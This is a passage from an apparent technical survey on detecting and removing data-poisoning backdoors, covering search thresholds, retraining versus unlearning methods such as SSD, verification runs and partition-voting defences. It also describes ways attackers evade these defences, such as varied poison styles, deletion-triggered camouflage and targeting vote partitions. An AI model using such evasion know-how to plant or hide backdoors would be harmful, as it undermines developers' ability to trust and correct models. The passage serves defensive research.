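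RepT's score is also hard to define for pretraining data, because it relies on the boundary between a prompt and an answer, which pretraining documents lack. A defender would have to compute signatures at many positions in every document, since the trigger could be anywhere. The RepT paper calls applying the method to pretraining data a substantial engineering challenge and does not attempt it. CodeTracer, which compares text instead of gradients or representations, still worked with 8 million clean files.

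### Which attacks suit which search

Most of the successful scores for single samples start from an input on which the attack works. Without one, a defender who suspects an attack can use Hammoudeh and Lowd's method of computing GAS scores for many test inputs and looking for those with an unusual number of very influential training samples. This ranked the attacked inputs almost perfectly for both backdoors and the text attack, but it can only find a triggered input if the tested inputs include one. Spectral signatures and the search for mutually supporting samples need no triggered input, which is a strong reason to use set-level methods before anyone has reported a problem.

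When a triggered example is available and the model represents the poisoned samples similarly, the evidence favours scoring samples individually over searching for them jointly. Individual scoring takes less computation and can still detect the poison when the poisoned samples are redundant. The defender still has to choose a quantity that reflects the bad behaviour, and should check for harmless samples with the same trigger.

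Varied poison is harder to find with scores for single samples. If an attacker writes the 250 samples in five unrelated styles, a report in one style may lead a similarity score to only a fifth of them, and the rest keep the backdoor working, as with the five clusters in Poison Forensics. *SAGE* describes this as a more fundamental weakness than attempts to evade its particular features. It doesn't test the weakness, but predicts that variety will make each poisoned sample less effective. If samples in different styles still support one another during training, a set-level search could do better by following those links from one style to the next. But variety can defeat some set-level methods too, since spectral signatures work only if the poisoned samples share a direction.

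## How much of the poisoned set must be found

A search that misses some of the poison can still be good enough, because the samples it misses may be too few to work. Suppose an attacker planted $k$ poisoned samples, the critical number is $c$, and the defender finds a share $r$ of the poison. Retraining without the samples found leaves $(1-r)k$ poisoned samples in the data, so it stops the attack only if

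$$(1-r)\,k < c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r > 1 - \frac{c}{k}$$

With a critical number of 100, the requirement depends on the size of the attack as follows:

| Poisoned samples planted | Samples the defender must find | Share of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | More than 150 | Over 60% |
| 500 | More than 400 | Over 80% |
| 5,000 | More than 4,900 | Over 98% |

In every row, the defender can miss 99 poisoned samples and still stop the attack, but that margin is very small when the attack is large. A search that finds 96 per cent of the poison, about what *SAGE* achieved against targeted attacks, would leave 20 samples out of 500 but 200 out of 5,000, which is twice the critical number.

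Real thresholds are gradual, so $c$ should be the count below which the attack is harmless, not the count at which it becomes reliable. For example, fifteen samples were too few to backdoor Lelle's smaller model reliably, but the attack still worked almost a third of the time.

The defender usually knows neither $k$ nor $c$, but a random audit at least gives an estimate of $r$, because reading a tenth of the data finds about a tenth of the poison. Finding 80 per cent of the poison this way therefore means reading about 80 per cent of the data.

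### Retraining after an incomplete search

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tested what happens when a developer knows about only some of the poisoned samples (*Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 2024). They added a small patch of white pixels to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and gave all 500 the same label. They then retrained the network without a random 10 per cent of the poisoned images, without 20 per cent, and so on up to all of them, using three seeds for each percentage.

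Retraining brought no improvement until the developer had found at least 80 per cent of the poisoned images. Even finding 80 per cent did not remove the backdoor, so the 100 remaining images could still sustain the attack. The rule predicts this pattern if the critical number is somewhat below 100.

Under the rule, attacks of different sizes should also fail when the same number of poisoned images remains, regardless of the share found. Goel and colleagues repeated the test with 100 and 1,000 poisoned images and describe the trends as similar. With 1,000, retraining still did poorly when the developer had found 80 per cent, which is consistent with the rule because 200 images remained. But they varied the share found in steps of ten percentage points, so their results locate the threshold only roughly.

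Label swapping had no such threshold. When the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, accuracy on those two classes after retraining rose steadily as the developer found more of the wrong labels. An incomplete search therefore partly repairs this kind of damage, though it may not help at all against a backdoor.

The rule also assumes that removing data never helps the attacker. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attack that breaks this assumption. The attacker plants samples that together have almost no effect on the model, then asks the developer to delete some of them, for example under a privacy law. The deleted samples were camouflage that cancelled the effect of the others, so the model retrained without them has the harmful behaviour.

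### Editing the model instead

Unlearning methods, like the one in Poison Forensics, adjust the trained model instead of retraining it from scratch. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, an unlearning method called Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10 per cent of the poison. The 450 poisoned images still unfound were far more than the attack needed, so the rule for retraining does not hold for SSD in this experiment.

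SSD looks for parameters that matter much more to the found poison than to the training data as a whole. Let $I_i^{\text{found}}$ and $I_i^{\text{all}}$ measure how sensitive the loss on each set is to parameter $\theta_i$. If the ratio between them exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, SSD shrinks the parameter:

$$\theta_i \;\rightarrow\; \theta_i \cdot \min\!\left( \lambda\,\frac{I_i^{\text{all}}}{I_i^{\text{found}}},\; 1 \right)$$

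The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly parameters shrink. With $\lambda = 1$ and a threshold of 50, a parameter with a ratio of 800 shrinks to 1/800 of its value, while one with a ratio of 20 is unchanged.

The network learned the same link between the patch and the label from every poisoned image, so a few of these images are enough to locate the parameters that encode it. SSD does no further training, so the network cannot relearn the link from poisoned images that the developer missed. Success depends on whether the found samples are representative rather than on how many remain.

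This depends on the behaviour being concentrated in a few parameters. Goel and colleagues found some parameters with ratios around 800 for the backdoor, but none above 200 for the swapped labels. SSD completely failed to repair the confusion between cats and dogs, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points.

Schoepf reduced the damage with a modified version of SSD, tested on the same benchmark. The scores below are averaged over two image collections, three attack sizes and different fractions of the poison being found. A score of 100 means the model correctly labels as many images with the trigger as a model retrained without any poison would.

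| Method | 10 to 100% of the poison found | One poisoned sample found | Change in ordinary accuracy (10 to 100% found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18 | 18 | None |
| Retraining without the found samples | 41 | 19 | About zero |
| SSD | 83 | 18 | −5.7 points |
| Modified SSD | 94 | 68 | −1.4 points |

A developer who uses such a method must decide when to stop without knowing which other images are poisoned. Accuracy on the remaining training data is a misleading guide because it falls when the repair works. The training set still lists the attacker's label as correct for the undiscovered poisoned images, so the network loses accuracy when it stops giving them that label. Schoepf therefore measures how often the network gives the attacker's label to the poisoned images already found, and stops once that rate has dropped to a fifth of its original value.

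Other editing methods do much worse. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned an image network and GPT-2, a small language model, and tested eight methods for removing the effects. Even with the complete set of poisoned samples and up to 10 per cent of the computation used in the original training, no method consistently matched retraining.

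The results depended on the attack. Poison meant to cause general damage had reduced the image network's accuracy to 69.6 per cent. Continuing to train on the clean data raised it to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent that retraining gave. The same treatment usually failed against targeted attacks. *MUBox* (2025), a later comparison of unlearning methods, also found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

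Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on linear models. First, retraining without the poison moves the parameters further than retraining without the same number of random clean samples, so a method that uses little computation may not move them far enough. Second, the required movement is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which clean data push the model. Similarly, in the trigger-weight example, training on clean samples cannot change a weight that those samples never use.

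SSD was one of the eight methods, so its success against the white patch does not carry over to every attack. In this study's targeted attack on images, each poisoned image was slightly altered in its own way, with no shared trigger, so SSD may have had no small group of parameters to shrink.

When poisoned samples share a trigger, a defender may need only the trigger and not the original samples. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) fine-tunes a backdoored model on a small set of new examples with the known trigger to isolate the parameter change associated with the backdoor. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) estimates a text backdoor's trigger from suspected samples and inserts it into clean text to make pairs for repairing the model. Its experiments do not measure how much of the poison was among the suspected samples, so they can't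 show how good the search for those samples has to be.

Unlearning can also strengthen a backdoor. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), this happened to a weak backdoor once the developer began to unlearn certain clean samples that had been suppressing it.

### Checking a candidate set

The direct way to check any list of suspected samples is to retrain the model without them and see whether the attack still works. *Delta-Influence* does this with the samples it has traced.

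Any change to the data can alter the outcome of training, so the defender should also retrain without a random set of the same size as the suspect set and compare the results. Suppose a data set of 10,000 samples contains 250 poisoned ones, the critical number is 100, and the defender has 200 suspects, of which 160 are poisoned. Removing the suspects leaves 90 poisoned samples and stops the attack. A random set of 200 contains about five poisoned samples, so removing it leaves about 245 and the attack still works.

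The defender should repeat the training runs without the suspects and those without a random set, using different seeds. If the attack fails in all three runs without the suspects and works in all three without a random set, that result would still arise by chance one time in 20. With five runs of each kind, it would arise by chance one time in 252.

Passing this test shows that removing the suspected set is enough to stop the attack on this model. The set may still include clean samples (40 in the example), and poisoned samples may remain in the data. In the example 90 remain, so the attacker needs to add only 10 more to reach the critical number.

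The poisoned samples that remain after cleaning may also be enough to compromise a different model. Ten poisoned samples had almost no effect on Lelle's smaller Qwen model but were usually enough to compromise the larger one. If ten remained after cleaning, a developer who tested only the smaller model would have concluded that the data was safe.

### What cheaper checks establish

Schoepf's image network takes 141 seconds to retrain on CIFAR-10, so ten runs take about 24 minutes. Pretraining Souly and colleagues' largest model ten times would require processing 2.6 trillion tokens. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the developer only has to repeat that stage, but a full check is rarely practical for poisoned pretraining data.

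Substituting a smaller model would save compute, but if the larger model's text were randomly cut to the smaller model's standard amount, too few poisoned documents would remain to produce the backdoor. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training the 600-million-parameter model on its standard amount of text takes about 1/470 of the compute needed for the 13-billion-parameter one. That amount is less than a twentieth of the larger model's text, and would contain about 12 of 250 poisoned documents.

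Keeping all the suspects in the selection solves that problem, but the small run then shows only that the suspects can cause the backdoor, not that removing them prevents it. Suppose the defender has found 120 of the 250 poisoned samples and the critical number is again 100. The small model learns the backdoor with the 120 suspects and not without them, because the selection includes only about six of the 130 that the search missed. Retraining the large model without the suspects would leave all 130 in place, which is more than the critical number, so the attack would still work.

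Testing removal properly requires training the small model on all the text. This takes about 22 times less compute than retraining the large model, but it does not show whether the large model would need fewer poisoned samples.

Unlearning the suspected samples takes even less compute, but the result is hard to interpret. The backdoor can survive even when the suspects are the entire poisoned set, as it did in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. It can also disappear while most of the poison is still in the data, as it did when SSD was given only a tenth of the poisoned samples.

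The usual tests of whether unlearning worked can also mislead. A common one checks whether the model's loss on the deleted samples is still suspiciously low, and most of the eight methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues also added random noise to some training images, saved a copy of the noise, and measured whether the model's gradients lined up with it. A model that had never trained on those images could match the noise only by chance. With this test, they found traces of the deleted samples after every method.

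### Protection without a search

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a way to limit the effect of poison without finding any of it. The defence, mentioned earlier with the lethal dose conjecture, takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based only on the sample's content, so adding or removing one sample changes at most one vote.

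Suppose 11 models judge whether an email is spam, and the vote is 8 to 3 for spam. An attacker who takes over one model moves one vote to the other side, which makes it 7 to 4. A second makes it 6 to 5, and only a third changes the result. In general, the vote withstands

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed samples. Here $v_1$ is the number of votes for the winner, $v_2$ is the number for its strongest rival, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down, so the spam vote withstands $\lfloor 5/2 \rfloor = 2$. An altered sample counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one part and the altered version may land in another.

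This guarantee also applies to data that already contain poison. If the attacker made no more than $\rho$ changes, the clean data would have produced the same answer. In a backdoor attack, this is the answer that clean models would give to the input with the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the defence therefore assumes the trigger alone would not fool an unpoisoned model.

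The guarantee covers the worst case, in which a single poisoned sample controls its model. The vote may withstand many more poisoned samples if the attack has a high critical number. If 250 poisoned samples fall evenly into 11 parts, each model trains on about 23. If each model needs 100 to learn the backdoor, none learns it. An attacker who knows the assignment rule could put 100 samples in each of three parts and overturn the vote with 300. This reasoning assumes that the critical number stays near 100 when a model trains on an eleventh of the data. The near-constant counts suggest this but do not prove it.

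Accuracy falls because each model learns from so little data. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The guarantee column gives the number of samples that can be added or removed with the vote still provably correct on half of the test images.

| Data set | Parts | Guarantee | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
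| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

Splitting the training data into more parts helps only while the models remain good enough to agree. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each sample to train several models, according to a fixed plan.

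Large language models need far more data than any of these classifiers. The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models, so withstanding 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 models in complete agreement. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each one 520 million. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion. All 500 models would also have to run for every answer.

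Voting is also awkward for text, because two models rarely write the same paragraph and so would have to vote on each token. The attacker then needs to change only one close vote to make all the models continue from a different text. The proof also requires that training on the same samples always gives exactly the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the samples and fixing the seed, but exact reproducibility is harder to achieve when training runs across thousands of processors.

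The method is more practical when the developer can trust most of what the models learn from. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can change labels but not images. All the models can then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and the developer has to divide only the labels. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89 per cent accurate, and for half of the test images it withstood 392 changed training labels. By analogy, a developer who trusts the pretraining data could divide only the fine-tuning data and have the resulting models vote on short answers, such as whether a message is spam. The guarantee would cover poison in the fine-tuning data but not in the pretraining text.
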